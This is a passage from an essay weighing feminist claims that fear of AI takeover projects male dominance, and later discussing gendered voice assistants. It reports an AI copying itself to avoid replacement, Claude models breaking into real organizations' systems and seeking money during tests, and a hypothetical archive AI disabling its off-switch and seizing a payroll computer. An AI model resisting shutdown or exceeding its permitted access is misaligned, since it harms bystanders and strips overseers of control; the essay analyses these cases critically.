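She also worries about what happens to actual men. In *The End of Men*, the journalist Hanna Rosin argues that women are better suited to a service economy. Zylinska objects that Rosin treats the loss of industrial jobs as natural, when it resulted from decisions by politicians and companies. She cites figures showing suicide as the leading cause of death among British men under 45. She adds that rule by women would not guarantee a happy society.

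She writes that the phrase "end of man" is "a diagnosis of a political condition" and not a psychological one. This is in tension with her search for unspoken desires and her picture of Adam in paradise "playing with himself". A reader can accept the political diagnosis without the psychology. If a few very rich people decide how humanity will be rescued, everyone else loses their say, whatever those few secretly want.

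### Mushrooms and "good-enough" worlds

Zylinska replaces Man with an idea of the person that draws on Donna Haraway and the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad. She says that relations come first and persons form out of them, whereas people usually picture separate individuals who then form relationships. A baby, for instance, becomes a person through years of being fed and talked to. She told The Believer that humans are also "a little bit non-human", because they carry bacteria and depend on other species to survive.

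Her main guide is the anthropologist Anna Tsing. Tsing's *The Mushroom at the End of the World* (2015) follows the matsutake, a delicacy in Japan that pickers gather as far away as Oregon and Yunnan. Many of the Oregon pickers are immigrants from Southeast Asia, and others are white Americans who have left or lost regular work. Tsing calls their situation precarity, "life without the promise of stability", and argues that it is now the ordinary condition of life. Anyone in this condition needs others to survive. She defines collaboration as "working across difference", which changes everyone who takes part.

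To avoid implying that a billionaire and a mushroom picker are equally precarious, Zylinska draws on the philosopher Judith Butler, who builds on the work of Emmanuel Levinas. Butler agrees that all human life is precarious but stresses that politics makes some lives much more so. A refugee's vulnerability obliges people who live in safety to justify their comfort.

Zylinska takes her picture of the Earth from the philosopher Isabelle Stengers, who calls it Gaia. Stengers's Gaia is a set of forces indifferent to human plans, not a kindly Mother Nature, and it will neither punish humanity nor save it. It "intrudes" on people who had assumed that the planet was arranged for their benefit. Tsing adds that a world shared with other species also has pests and diseases, so nobody can hope for harmony. People can at best aim for "good-enough" worlds, which are "always imperfect and under revision".

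Zylinska also made a six-minute film, *Exit Man*, from her own black-and-white photographs and some archive images. It presents a "local museum of the Anthropocene", as if a visitor were looking back on the human epoch. One sign reads, "the lifestyle you ordered is currently out of stock". This is the ironic imitation that Keller recommended, because it describes the end of the world as a stock shortage.

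This ethics is difficult to apply because almost everything is a relation, including a tapeworm's dependence on its host. Zylinska recognizes the problem and says that accepting dependence doesn't mean welcoming cancer cells, and that people must answer for the distinctions they draw. But she offers no rule for drawing them, because she wants an ethics that makes people responsible without telling them what to do.

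### An illustration: the hospital's night calls

A hospital board, for example, might have to decide whether to let an AI system answer patients' calls at night. The seller says that the system will soon be better than any doctor and that hospitals that wait will close, which leaves the board no choice but to buy it. One board member replies that superintelligence will kill everyone anyway, so it hardly matters what the board decides.

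A board that followed Zylinska would first ask who depends on whom. The list would include the nurses who answer the phone now, the woman who calls for her father because he speaks no English, the contract workers who labeled the training data, and the town whose water cools the data center. The board would then ask who has the least protection if things go wrong, perhaps a nurse on a temporary contract or a patient whose accent the system mishears. It would invite these people to help design a trial and be ready to change its plans after hearing them. The result might be a modest six-month trial in which the system handles requests for repeat prescriptions and a nurse takes every call about pain. The arrangement would end unless the board voted to renew it.

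This is sensible, and a careful manager might do much of it without having heard of Tsing or Butler. Zylinska adds a longer list of people to consider, since few hospitals would think of the contract workers or the town. The board couldn't use her approach to decide how many missed heart attacks to tolerate, or whom to side with if the nurses and the patients disagreed. It would help even less in deciding whether to train a much more powerful model, because that depends mainly on how dangerous the model is likely to be.

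### From the planet to AI

*The End of Man* is mostly about climate, population and politics, and treats AI as one escape route among several. It came out more than four years before ChatGPT, and introduces Sam Altman as a venture capitalist who chairs "the OpenAI project". Zylinska made the link with AI more directly in an essay published the same year as the book, suggesting that the new interest in AI was an indirect response to the planetary crisis. She added that a feminist counterapocalypse would not oppose technology.

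Zylinska (2020) develops the suggestion in *AI Art*, arguing that "AI" should also stand for the "Anthropocene Imperative", the duty to respond to the crisis while there is still time. She also argues that AI research looks like a "displacement activity", something people do to avoid a more urgent task. Her evidence includes the founding meeting of the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The physicist Max Tegmark, one of the founders, reported broad agreement there that the first major goal should be AI safety. He reasoned that climate change might cause havoc in 50 to 200 years, whereas AI would probably have a greater impact within decades and might also help solve the climate problem.

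Zylinska answers that climate change is already harming people, and that it must be "more fun" for researchers to go on playing with computers. She also enjoys the irony that rising seas threaten the headquarters of Facebook and Google. She is right about the harm, but her remark about fun is a guess at motives, and whether Tegmark's reason is right doesn't depend on what he enjoys. To show displacement, she would need evidence that people who work on AI do less about the climate than they otherwise would.

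She is less dismissive of the danger than her tone suggests. She thought that worrying about AGI in 2020 was premature, but she said this did not mean that intelligent machines would never threaten the human species. She relied on Tegmark's report that hardly anyone expected such machines soon. That report is out of date now that some AI developers say AGI is here.

In the meantime, she wanted regulation and "better stories about AI". She distrusted the technology industry's talk of ethics, which she thought was often a smokescreen. Her examples of better stories come from art. In *Lauren!*, the artist Lauren McCarthy installs cameras, microphones and door locks in volunteers' homes and then acts as a human version of Amazon's Alexa, watching them and switching on their lights. Being watched feels much stranger when a person is doing it, and people may start to wonder what the machine was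 doing all along.

One of Zylinska's own projects shows how hard her ethics is to practice. For *View from the Window*, she commissioned photographs from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, hoping to give these badly paid people some pleasure and control. In a footnote, she says she had to reject a fifth of the first submissions because they were stock photos or had broken download links. Workers normally aren't paid for rejected tasks. She had good reason to reject the stock photos, but rejecting someone's work over a broken link would have made that worker's position more precarious.

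Her later work involves AI more directly. She made some of the artworks in *The Perception Machine* (2023) with AI, and according to SXSW London's *Joanna Zylinska*, she now studies perception and cognition where human and machine intelligence meet.

### Real fires and false alarms

Keller retells a story from the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. A fire breaks out backstage in a theater, and a clown comes out to warn the audience. They think it is part of the act and applaud, and when he repeats the warning, they cheer louder. Keller says that environmentalists have often felt like that clown. People who warn about AI could say the same. To learn whether there was a fire, someone had to look backstage rather than study the clown's costume or his taste for melodrama.

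The main weakness of the counterapocalypse is that it can only identify an apocalyptic way of talking, which people use about real disasters as well as imaginary ones. In the 1990s Keller could treat the end of the world mainly as a dangerous story. By 2021 she wrote that it could "no longer be mocked as simple delusion", because rising temperatures might end the human world, though not the Earth. She changed her mind because of temperature measurements, which her theory of apocalypse could not have predicted.

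Zylinska contrasts climate change, which is hurting people now, with dangers from AI that were still speculative when she wrote. The contrast suggests giving more attention to dangers that are already hurting people. That is a reasonable test, but it fails for dangers that arrive all at once. In 1939 no atomic bomb had ever killed anyone, and the physicists who feared one had only calculations as evidence.

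Other critics reach a similar conclusion about priorities without discussing masculinity. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the literature on existential risks from AI. According to Human-IST's *New paper* (2026), they found that speculative and humanlike pictures of AI dominate this literature, and they want researchers to focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on how AI is built into society. Zylinska's practical advice could therefore be sound even if she were wrong about gender.

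She wants to change which futures people can imagine. Her defenders can say that she never set out to forecast anything, so it is no failure that she can't tell a false alarm from a true one. She told The Believer that there is something disabling about watching the catastrophe on a screen. She also pointed out that many peoples have already lived through the end of their world, so a story about what will happen to "us all" leaves out much of history. It is unclear whether her own stories make anyone less passive, because she doesn't report what viewers of *Exit Man* did afterwards.

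The reply is strongest where people's beliefs about the future affect what happens. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine, but he later changed his mind. In a 1998 note that Zylinska quotes, he says that "survival" should probably be "extinction", that international competition makes it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings". If every government and company believes this, each will keep building because it expects the others to, which will help make the belief true. People who can picture an agreement to slow down are more likely to try for one. They would still have to find out whether Good was right about the danger from the machines.

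## Is the fear of a dominating AI a projection of male dominance?

I. J. Good expected machines to take over from people, and many who warn about AI today expect the same. Some critics reply that these people are projecting, or attributing their own motives to machines. In the critics' view, they are used to ruling others and believe their intelligence entitles them to, so they imagine that anything more intelligent will want to rule them.

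The main reply is that a machine could be very dangerous without wanting to rule anyone. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Anthropic examined its own cases, and its findings look more like this kind of danger than like a craving for power.

### The right of the clever to rule

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave gives the most careful version of the argument. He starts with Aristotle, who held that people with reason should rule and that people without it were slaves by nature. Aristotle thought men had more reason than women, and that people who worked with their minds had more than those who worked with their bodies. For most of the next two thousand years, European rulers relied more on divine or inherited right. The argument from intelligence returned in the seventeenth century,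 when Europeans wanted to justify taking colonies. In the early twentieth century, the American psychologist Lewis Terman, who developed an influential IQ test, expected such tests to show that educated white men deserved their position.

Cave argues that people who grow up believing that intelligence entitles people to power will naturally expect a more intelligent machine to become their master. The elite also has the most to lose, because it must either hand its position to the machines or give up that belief. Cave quotes a 2016 remark by the AI researcher Kate Crawford that the "loudest voices" warning about superintelligence were affluent white men. He suggests that people whom such men already dominate may be less worried.

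Cave says only that this history makes the fear "easier to understand", which is a claim about where the fear comes from. His history involves race and class as much as sex, so "male dominance" covers only part of it. Crawford's remark is weak evidence, because affluent white men have had the loudest voices on most subjects. A better test would be to ask people how far they think clever people should rule, and check whether those who favor this most are also the most likely to expect AI to seize power.

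A history of conquest can also be a reason for fear. Cave mentions H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, in which Martians invade England. Wells's narrator compares the invasion to European settlers' destruction of the Tasmanians. An Englishman who feared similar treatment might have been projecting, but he was also remembering a real event. However, his evidence was about how humans behave, and a machine may behave quite differently.

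### Patriarchy's fear of itself

The Swedish writer Katrine Kielos-Marçal (2024) offers a bolder version in *Why men shouldn't control artificial intelligence*. Its subheading reads, "Existential anxiety about AI is just patriarchy's fear of itself." She thinks science fiction has shaped ideas about AI more than ideas about any other technology, and she begins by asking whose plots these are. Her example is a November 2023 conversation between Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. Musk mentioned his fear of killer robots, and Sunak was relieved that the ones he had seen in films had an off-switch.

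She compares deadly AI to the monsters of earlier societies, which show "what really makes us anxious" (quoted by the blogger Anders Thoresson, 2024). She also objects that people learn to see technology as an unstoppable force they can only adapt to.

The conversation shows that two powerful men thought about AI through films. It doesn't show that they had no other reason to worry, so it doesn't support the word "just". Her objection to treating technology as unstoppable is stronger, and people who think AI is very dangerous can share it, since they too want someone to be able to stop AI.

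Pamela McCorduck, a writer who had known many of AI's founders, made a similar diagnosis in a 2019 memoir. In an extract, *Panic and Privilege* (McCorduck, 2020), she recalls laughing with friends about the alarmed articles of the mid-2010s and telling them, "These guys have always been the smartest one on the block." She noticed that very few women wrote about AI in the same way.

McCorduck applied the idea of the "male gaze", which the film critic Laura Mulvey introduced in 1975. Mulvey argued that films tell their stories from a man's point of view and calm men's anxiety about women by keeping them passive and obedient. McCorduck found that she could replace "women" with "AI" in many of Mulvey's sentences. On this reading, men fear that something they own will start to act for itself, whereas the elite Cave describes fears being outranked. McCorduck still didn't conclude that AI was safe,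 and she took seriously an engineer's warning that companies were automating cars too quickly.

The projection argument has also appeared as parody in *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, a hoax paper by Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose. Writing as a fictitious scholar, they claimed that straight white men fear AI will subordinate them as they have subordinated others. The hoaxers wanted to show that journals would publish incoherent theory. By their own account, the paper passed its first round of review at the journal *Feminist Theory*, and the reviewers asked only for cuts and formatting. That would reflect badly on the reviewers, but the claim isn't false just because the hoaxers thought it absurd. Even if men's fear of AI does come from their own habit of ruling, the fear could still be justified.

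### Pinker's alpha males

The psychologist Steven Pinker reached much the same conclusion without feminist theory. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal. The goal itself comes from elsewhere, so "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Some humans want to dominate because natural selection shaped their brains and hormones that way, but machines did not evolve by natural selection. Pinker finds it telling that technology forecasters rarely imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to rule.

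Pinker has also used the word "projection", and traces the fear to the myths of Prometheus and Pandora. But he disagrees with the feminist critics about where the wish to dominate comes from, attributing it to testosterone rather than, as Cave does, to a history of people justifying their power. Many feminists would reject his phrase "female lines" because it treats gentleness as women's nature, which was also Boran's criticism of Hinton's maternal machines.

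Pinker's point about ancestry is also weaker than it was in 2015. Today's language models learn from human writing, which is full of ambition and revenge, so they might imitate these motives without any hormones. A feminist essay, DAME's *The Well Actually* (2023), mocks the endless worry about imagined robots that learned from "men who fancied themselves kings and captains of industry". But the worry would be reasonable if real machines did learn from such men.

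### Chiang's corporations

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discusses the fear of AI without reference to masculinity. He takes up Musk's example of an AI that is asked to pick strawberries, keeps improving itself, and finally destroys civilization to cover the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies already pursue a goal with such "monomaniacal focus".

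The strawberry-picking AI lacks what Chiang calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea. The people who run corporations presumably have this ability, but he thinks the market gives them little reason to use it. Chiang thinks men like Musk and Bill Gates are sincerely afraid, and that they expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing "because that's the attitude they adopted". If they had invented the danger to distract the public, he says, Mark Zuckerberg should have been giving the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was fairly complacent.

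Yet the comparison also gives people a reason to fear the machine. A corporation can do great damage in pursuit of a narrow goal even though some of the people in it may object. A machine with the same goal and nobody inside to object could be worse. *Why We Fear AI* makes the related argument that machines seem to have a will of their own because their owners need them to produce a profit. On this view, people who fear the machine have noticed something real about how its owners will use it.

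### An archive and an off-switch

The main reply to the projection argument is that the fear doesn't depend on an AI wanting to dominate. In a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown and try to acquire resources unless its designers took special care. Nick Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot told to fetch coffee, which would resist being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

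Two ideas support the reply, and O'Sullivan defines both. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and moral values are independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any final goal leads an AI to seek power and resources, because these are useful for so many goals.

Suppose a town archive asks an AI to catalogue as many old letters as it can in 100 days. It can catalogue 100 a day on its own computer. The archivists plan to switch the AI off after 80 days to save money. It could also double its speed by taking over the computer that runs the town's payroll.

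| What the AI does | Letters catalogued |
|---|---|
| Accepts the shutdown and uses its own computer | 8,000 |
| Prevents the shutdown and uses its own computer | 10,000 |
| Accepts the shutdown and takes the payroll computer | 16,000 |
| Prevents the shutdown and takes the payroll computer | 20,000 |

If only the number of letters counts, the AI's best plan is to take the computer and disable the off-switch. The archivists and the people who don't get paid are in its way, but it has no pride and no interest in ruling the archivists.

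The example works only if the AI can plan, knows that the archivists intend to switch it off, has some way of stopping them, and has no other goal that outweighs the letters. The archivists could try to make it safe by asking for exactly 8,000 letters. But Bostrom argues that a machine can never be completely certain it has reached a target like this, so it might keep gathering resources to check its count.

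Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complain that Pinker has overlooked this argument, which is a little unfair. His 2015 essay mentions the worry that an AI might be so good at reaching one goal that it would "run roughshod over the others". He replied that engineers would build in safeguards, as they do for table saws. He added that they would have plenty of time because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", though it has since been very fast.

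In a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker adds that a system that turned people into paperclips would be "artificially stupid". This fits badly with his own definition of intelligence, since a machine can be very good at finding ways to reach a foolish goal. His better point is that no technologically sophisticated society would build such a system and give it power, though whether that is true depends on how careful companies are.

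### Whose idea of an agent?

Critics can answer that the archive's AI resembles a particular kind of person, one who has a single goal and nobody to look after, never has enough, and sees other people only as help or as obstacles. Chiang thinks the fear of such machines reflects "the inability of technologists to conceive of moderation as a virtue". O'Sullivan traces the idea of intelligence as pure calculation to the RAND Corporation, a think tank whose strategists simulated nuclear wars. Cohn later studied strategists like them.

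This answer is partly right. Needing resources and wanting to stay alive are not masculine traits, since a mother raising a child also needs food and has to survive. But she has other goals and other people to consider, and she stops cooking when everyone has eaten. The theorists agree that the archive's AI has no such limits, and this is what worries them.

Russell has proposed a different kind of machine, designed to do what people want but uncertain what that is. Suppose the AI assigns an 80 percent chance to its work helping the archivists, which earns 10 points, and a 20 percent chance to its work ruining the letters, which loses 20 points. If it disables the switch and carries on, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. If it leaves the switch alone, and the archivists can tell when it is doing damage, they will stop it only then. Its expected score is then 0.8 × 10 +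 0.2 × 0 = 8 points, so it does better by leaving the switch alone.

The calculation works only if the AI cares about what the archivists want and the archivists judge well. Still, it supports the critics' point that the single-minded agent is one design among several. But a company could build such an agent on purpose or produce one by accident in training.

### What the models did

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in London about a chatbot that learned researchers were going to replace it with a different version on another server. Hinton said it copied itself onto that server, and he concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) compares his performance to telling a ghost story with a flashlight under his chin. The chatbot's behavior could come from a wish to survive, from a task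 that the replacement would have interrupted, or even from imitating stories in which machines behave this way.

Anthropic examined its own cases in much more detail. During security tests, its Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations after being wrongly told that they had no internet access. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the company announced the first three incidents days after OpenAI disclosed a similar one. At first, Anthropic said the models had falsely believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

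In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic (2026) reported that the models had often ignored or misread evidence that the systems were real. It attributed the incidents to this "biased reasoning" and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. One model looked for money and online accounts because it needed them for the next step of its task. Anthropic found no evidence that any model had goals beyond the one it had been given.

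This counts against the idea that only an alpha male could imagine an AI that tramples on people. The models did harm, and one sought resources, apparently without any wish to rule. But they weren't much like the archive's AI either. In some cases they tried to stop the task. One gave up its attack once it realized the systems were real, though when Anthropic re-ran the episode, it usually carried on. Another attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack. An AI that cared only about its task would have ignored those signs unless they affected its chances of success.

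In a simulated test that Anthropic built afterwards, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 percent for two newer models. Anthropic warns that the test encouraged bad behavior, so the figures may be too high. Even so, the newer models' lower rates suggest that recklessness doesn't simply increase with intelligence and that training can reduce it. The company found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but it suspects that models become more likely to cross boundaries when flawed training tasks reward cheating.

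This evidence supports Chiang's complaint about business better than it supports a theory about men. A company that rewards a model for finishing tasks by any available means may get a model that behaves like the companies he describes, but the rewards would presumably have the same effect whoever chose them.

Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has asked METR to investigate independently. It also regrets making strong claims in July about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". This lesson, like Cohn's warning about imagery, applies to critics who infer a man's motives from his talk of killer robots.

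### What the employees fear

Some people who work on these systems now fear them. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the journalist Madison Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer thought the companies could release them safely. Some believed the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

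If these accounts are accurate, the employees' fear comes at least partly from watching the models, not just from their own psychology. The employees may still be wrong. Mills's sources are anonymous and describe tests that outsiders can't examine, and people can read their own motives into a test result as easily as into a film. Her report also doesn't give the sex of those who are afraid, so it can't show whether men are more likely to be afraid.

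Some employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is close to Chiang's view of where the danger lies. Anthropic told her that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases.

None of this settles what a superintelligent machine would do. According to Mills, even the companies' internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. In Anthropic's incidents, each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours and involved a single model working alone on a task people had given it. A much more capable system that worked for months might seek lasting control, because control helps with almost any task. Better training might instead make it more willing to stop when people object.

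## Why are assistants given women's voices while superintelligence is imagined as a master?

People who fear an AI takeover imagine AI as a ruler or a rival, but many of them first spoke to an AI that did small tasks for them, such as setting kitchen timers. Apple launched Siri in 2011, and Microsoft's Cortana and Amazon's Alexa followed in 2014. In the United States, all three had women's voices and a deferential manner. CBS News reported in 2019 that these three and Google Assistant still used a woman's voice by default. Feminist critics suspect that the same prejudice shapes both the assistants and the imagined ruler, because people expect a servant to be a woman and a master to be a man. There is good evidence that companies and customers associate service with women. The evidence that people picture a ruling machine as a man is much weaker, and some of the best-known rebel machines in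 fiction are female.

### "I'd blush if I could"

In 2017 the journalist Leah Fessler tested for Quartz how Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home responded to sexual harassment, repeating insults, sexual comments and demands to each. The assistants mostly gave evasive replies, sometimes joked or flirted, and rarely objected. When she called Siri a bitch, its first reply was "I'd blush if I could." Siri told her to stop only after she had made the same sexual remark eight times in a row. It never told her to stop when she repeatedly called it a giraffe, so Apple had apparently written the objection for harassment and set the threshold very high.

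UNESCO's *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a report on women and digital skills, takes its title from a reply by Siri. According to MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study*, UNESCO found that assistants almost never answered negatively or called a user's words inappropriate, however cruel they were. UNESCO blamed the shortage of women in the teams that build assistants. According to UNESCO figures in UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, women made up 12 percent of AI researchers and 6 percent of software developers.

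Ordinary customer service explains some of the replies. Alexa often answered an insult with "Thanks for the feedback", which is what companies tell angry customers of either sex. Amazon told Fessler that it wanted Alexa to discourage insults without sounding snarky, and it would presumably want the same from a male assistant. "I'd blush if I could" is harder to explain this way, because it is written as the reply of a woman who enjoys the attention.

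Cortana fits UNESCO's explanation fairly well. Deborah Harrison, one of Cortana's writers, told a conference in 2016 that people have long-standing expectations of women in assistant roles, and that her team didn't want Cortana to be subservient. Fessler judged Cortana the most defiant of the four assistants, although it also answered some of her remarks by searching the web for pornography. Cortana is only one product, and Harrison was one of several people who shaped it.

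Some users resented even mild defiance. In *Guilty Memory of the Future*, the sociologist Katherine Cross (2017) quotes a Reddit commenter who was furious that Microsoft had programmed Cortana to rebuff flirtation. The commenter wrote that Cortana's "entire purpose is to do what people tell her to" and that an "independent woman" would make useless software. Cross thinks the comment shows why companies make assistants female: a man can say "Hey, bitch" while giving an order and still get cheerful service. One comment can't show how many users felt this way, but there is better evidence that harassment was common. Harrison said that many early questions to Cortana were about its sex life, and the head of a company that made an assistant for drivers told Fessler that 5 percent of its recorded interactions were sexually explicit.

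UNESCO's director for gender equality, Saniye Gülser Corat, said that "hardwired subservience" affects how people speak to female voices and how women respond to requests. Lists of assistants' replies cannot establish this because they don't show how users later treated women. To test it, a researcher would have to give some households a compliant assistant and others one that objects, then compare how people in those households spoke to women.

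Companies began changing the replies before UNESCO's report. Amazon gave Alexa a "disengagement mode" in the spring of 2017, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple under fire for Siri's responses to 'sexual harassment'* (2017). KTVU's *UN report highlights gender bias in AI personal assistants* adds that some of the most flirtatious answers disappeared after online petitions later that year. By April 2019, Siri answered the insult with "I don't know how to respond to that". UNESCO wanted assistants to say "no" or "that is not appropriate", according to The Week's *How smart speaker AIs such as Alexa and Siri reinforce gender bias*. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, criticizes the newer replies for still deflecting abuse instead of refusing it.

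A chatbot can produce a flirtatious line that nobody wrote. In *#MeToo Alexa*, Cercas Curry and Rieser compared how different kinds of chatbots responded to sexual harassment. The commercial assistants mainly avoided answering. Systems that had learned to talk from data were often incoherent and sometimes risked sounding flirtatious. Hiring more women to write replies would not by itself have fixed those systems, though people still chose the data and decided that the results were fit to release.

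### The wife in the speaker

Alison Adam complained that AI researchers of the 1980s modeled minds without domestic duties such as feeding others. Home assistants later took on some of this domestic work, and were given women's voices. In *The Smart Wife*, Strengers and Kennedy (2020) call their work "wifework", meaning domestic jobs that traditionally fell to wives. They argue that the devices were modeled mainly on the American housewife of the 1950s, who was white, middle class and nurturing and kept a spotless home. In a review of the book, Paxling notes that men are more likely than women to buy smart-home products.

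Another reviewer, Maines, compares the book to "I Want a Wife", a 1971 essay by the feminist Judy Syfers. Syfers listed everything a wife does, including chores, child care, shopping and sex, and asked who wouldn't want one. Her joke depends on a woman wanting a wife too, so the wish to have someone else run the house is not especially masculine, even if the culture gave the job to women. Strengers and Kennedy's history supports the claim about imagery, because it explains why a helpful household machine would remind people of a wife. It is weaker evidence about why particular men buy one, since men buy more of many gadgets and a speaker that turns off the lights does nearly none of the work Syfers listed.

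### What the customers wanted

According to Gendered Innovations, companies usually defend their choice by saying that people prefer female voices, especially from someone who is helping them. Fessler agrees that this preference is the real reason. She dismisses as myths the technical explanations that high voices are easier to hear and that small speakers reproduce low voices badly. She quotes the Stanford researcher Clifford Nass, who said it was much easier to find a female voice that everyone likes than a male one. But she doesn't give sales figures, and the spokespeople she quotes discuss the assistants' personalities without explaining their voices.

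If Nass was right about customers' taste, a company run entirely by women could have chosen the same voice to sell more speakers. That weakens the claim about male engineers' motives, including the suggestion in *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* that a female chatbot simply appeals more to an almost all-male team.

The market explanation does much less to weaken the claim that people see serving as female. Fessler also quotes the journalist Jessi Hempel, who wrote that people hear a female voice as helping them solve their own problems and a male voice as an authority that supplies the answer. On this account, people choose the female voice because they want to be the boss of their technology, and companies that tested voices on customers were measuring the stereotype the critics describe and then building it into the product.

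A more independent explanation is that Apple's choice of voices may have depended partly on which existing recordings it could license. The first American Siri used the voice of Susan Bennett, who had recorded it for a speech technology company in 2005, years before Siri existed. In Britain, Siri launched with the voice of the broadcaster Jon Briggs, who had also made his recordings years earlier. Apple was evidently willing to sell an obedient assistant that sounded like a man.

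Older machines often sounded male. Stephen Hawking's speech synthesizer used a voice that the engineer Dennis Klatt had based on his own, probably for convenience. IBM's Watson, which beat two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, also had a man's voice. IBM presented Watson as an expert, while Apple introduced Siri to Americans that year as a helper with a woman's voice, so this pair fits the critics' theory. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023) describes a similar division among robots, with male personas for jobs that seem to need strength and leadership. But the British Siri was also a helper and had a man's voice, which the theory would not have predicted.

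Default voices have since become less uniformly female. In 2021 Apple stopped giving new English-speaking users a female Siri by default and asked them to pick a voice during setup, as UNESCO had recommended. Developers in Denmark made a voice called Q, pitched between 145 and 175 hertz, a range that listeners find hard to classify as male or female. Microsoft discontinued Cortana. OpenAI offered five voices when it added speech to ChatGPT in September 2023.

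One of the five, called Sky, caused a public dispute in May 2024. Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the film *Her*, said that Sky sounded "eerily similar" to her. She said that Sam Altman had tried to hire her the previous September, that she had declined, and that he asked her to reconsider two days before OpenAI demonstrated a new model. Altman posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration. OpenAI withdrew the voice, but said that it had cast a different actress as Sky before approaching Johansson and had never meant to imitate Johansson.

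The quarrel was mainly about consent, but Johansson also said in her statement that Altman had told her that her voice would comfort people and help them feel at ease with the change AI was bringing. If her account is accurate, it is unusually direct evidence that the head of a company trying to build AGI wanted a particular woman's voice partly because he thought it would calm people. It doesn't show that the voice would have worked, or that Altman thought only a woman could sound comforting.

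### The gender people give a chatbot

A text-only chatbot has no voice, so researchers can study which gender people assign to it on their own. *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) reports five studies with a total of 1,552 people.

| People | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | Watched ChatGPT inform, write, code or summarize, then judged its gender | Of those who had to choose male or female, 75% chose male |
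| 201 | Watched a different demonstration and judged its gender | Of those who could choose "neutral", 93% did; 7% chose male and none female |
| 400 | Read a one-line description and gave ChatGPT a first name | 81% of the names they considered male or female were male |
| 150 | Watched it summarize an article, then named it | 85% of such names were male |
| 300 | Watched it either comfort a user or summarize text, then judged its gender | Comforting leaned female and summarizing leaned male |

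In the second study, most people didn't think ChatGPT had a gender, and they preferred "male" mainly when the researchers forced them to choose. The naming studies partly avoid the problem of a forced choice because they never ask about ChatGPT's gender directly, though asking for a human name still pushes people towards a gender. The most popular name was Chad, perhaps because it sounds like "ChatGPT". When Wong and Kim removed every name beginning with "Ch", 78 percent of the remaining gendered names in the larger study were male.

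The last study is the most useful for the critics. Both groups judged the same product, but their average ratings differed by 0.56 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Each group's average was less than 0.3 standard deviations from the middle of the scale, so one short video was enough to move people from a slight lean one way to a slight lean the other. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) summarizes another study, which found that people's tendency to see a chatbot as male fell to about zero when the chatbot worked as a nurse.

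Newer models still lean slightly male. In October 2026, for *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 American adults each hold five three-minute chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. The researchers told the models how masculine or feminine to be, and the participants, who knew they were talking to AI, rated them from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). Models told to be "neither masculine nor feminine" averaged 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. The researchers warn that this isn't how people would rate a model given no instruction about gender.

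The participants' explanations suggest that they judged gender by style and subject matter. They called the masculine style "logical" and "to the point", or "blunt", and the feminine style "warm" or "annoying". One person rated a chatbot meant to seem very feminine as slightly masculine because it showed knowledge of mixed martial arts. Another took football as a sign of masculinity, then remembered that she had watched a game herself the day before.

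Gender labels also change how people treat a machine. Researchers at LMU Munich and Trinity College Dublin had more than 400 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. The players tended to exploit AI partners labeled female and distrust those labeled male. LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025) says both tendencies were about as strong as with human partners, while Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* says they were stronger. The result resembles the critics' contrast between a woman to use and a man to fear. But the researchers chose the labels, so the experiment doesn't show which gender people would give a powerful machine.

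### Is the master a man?

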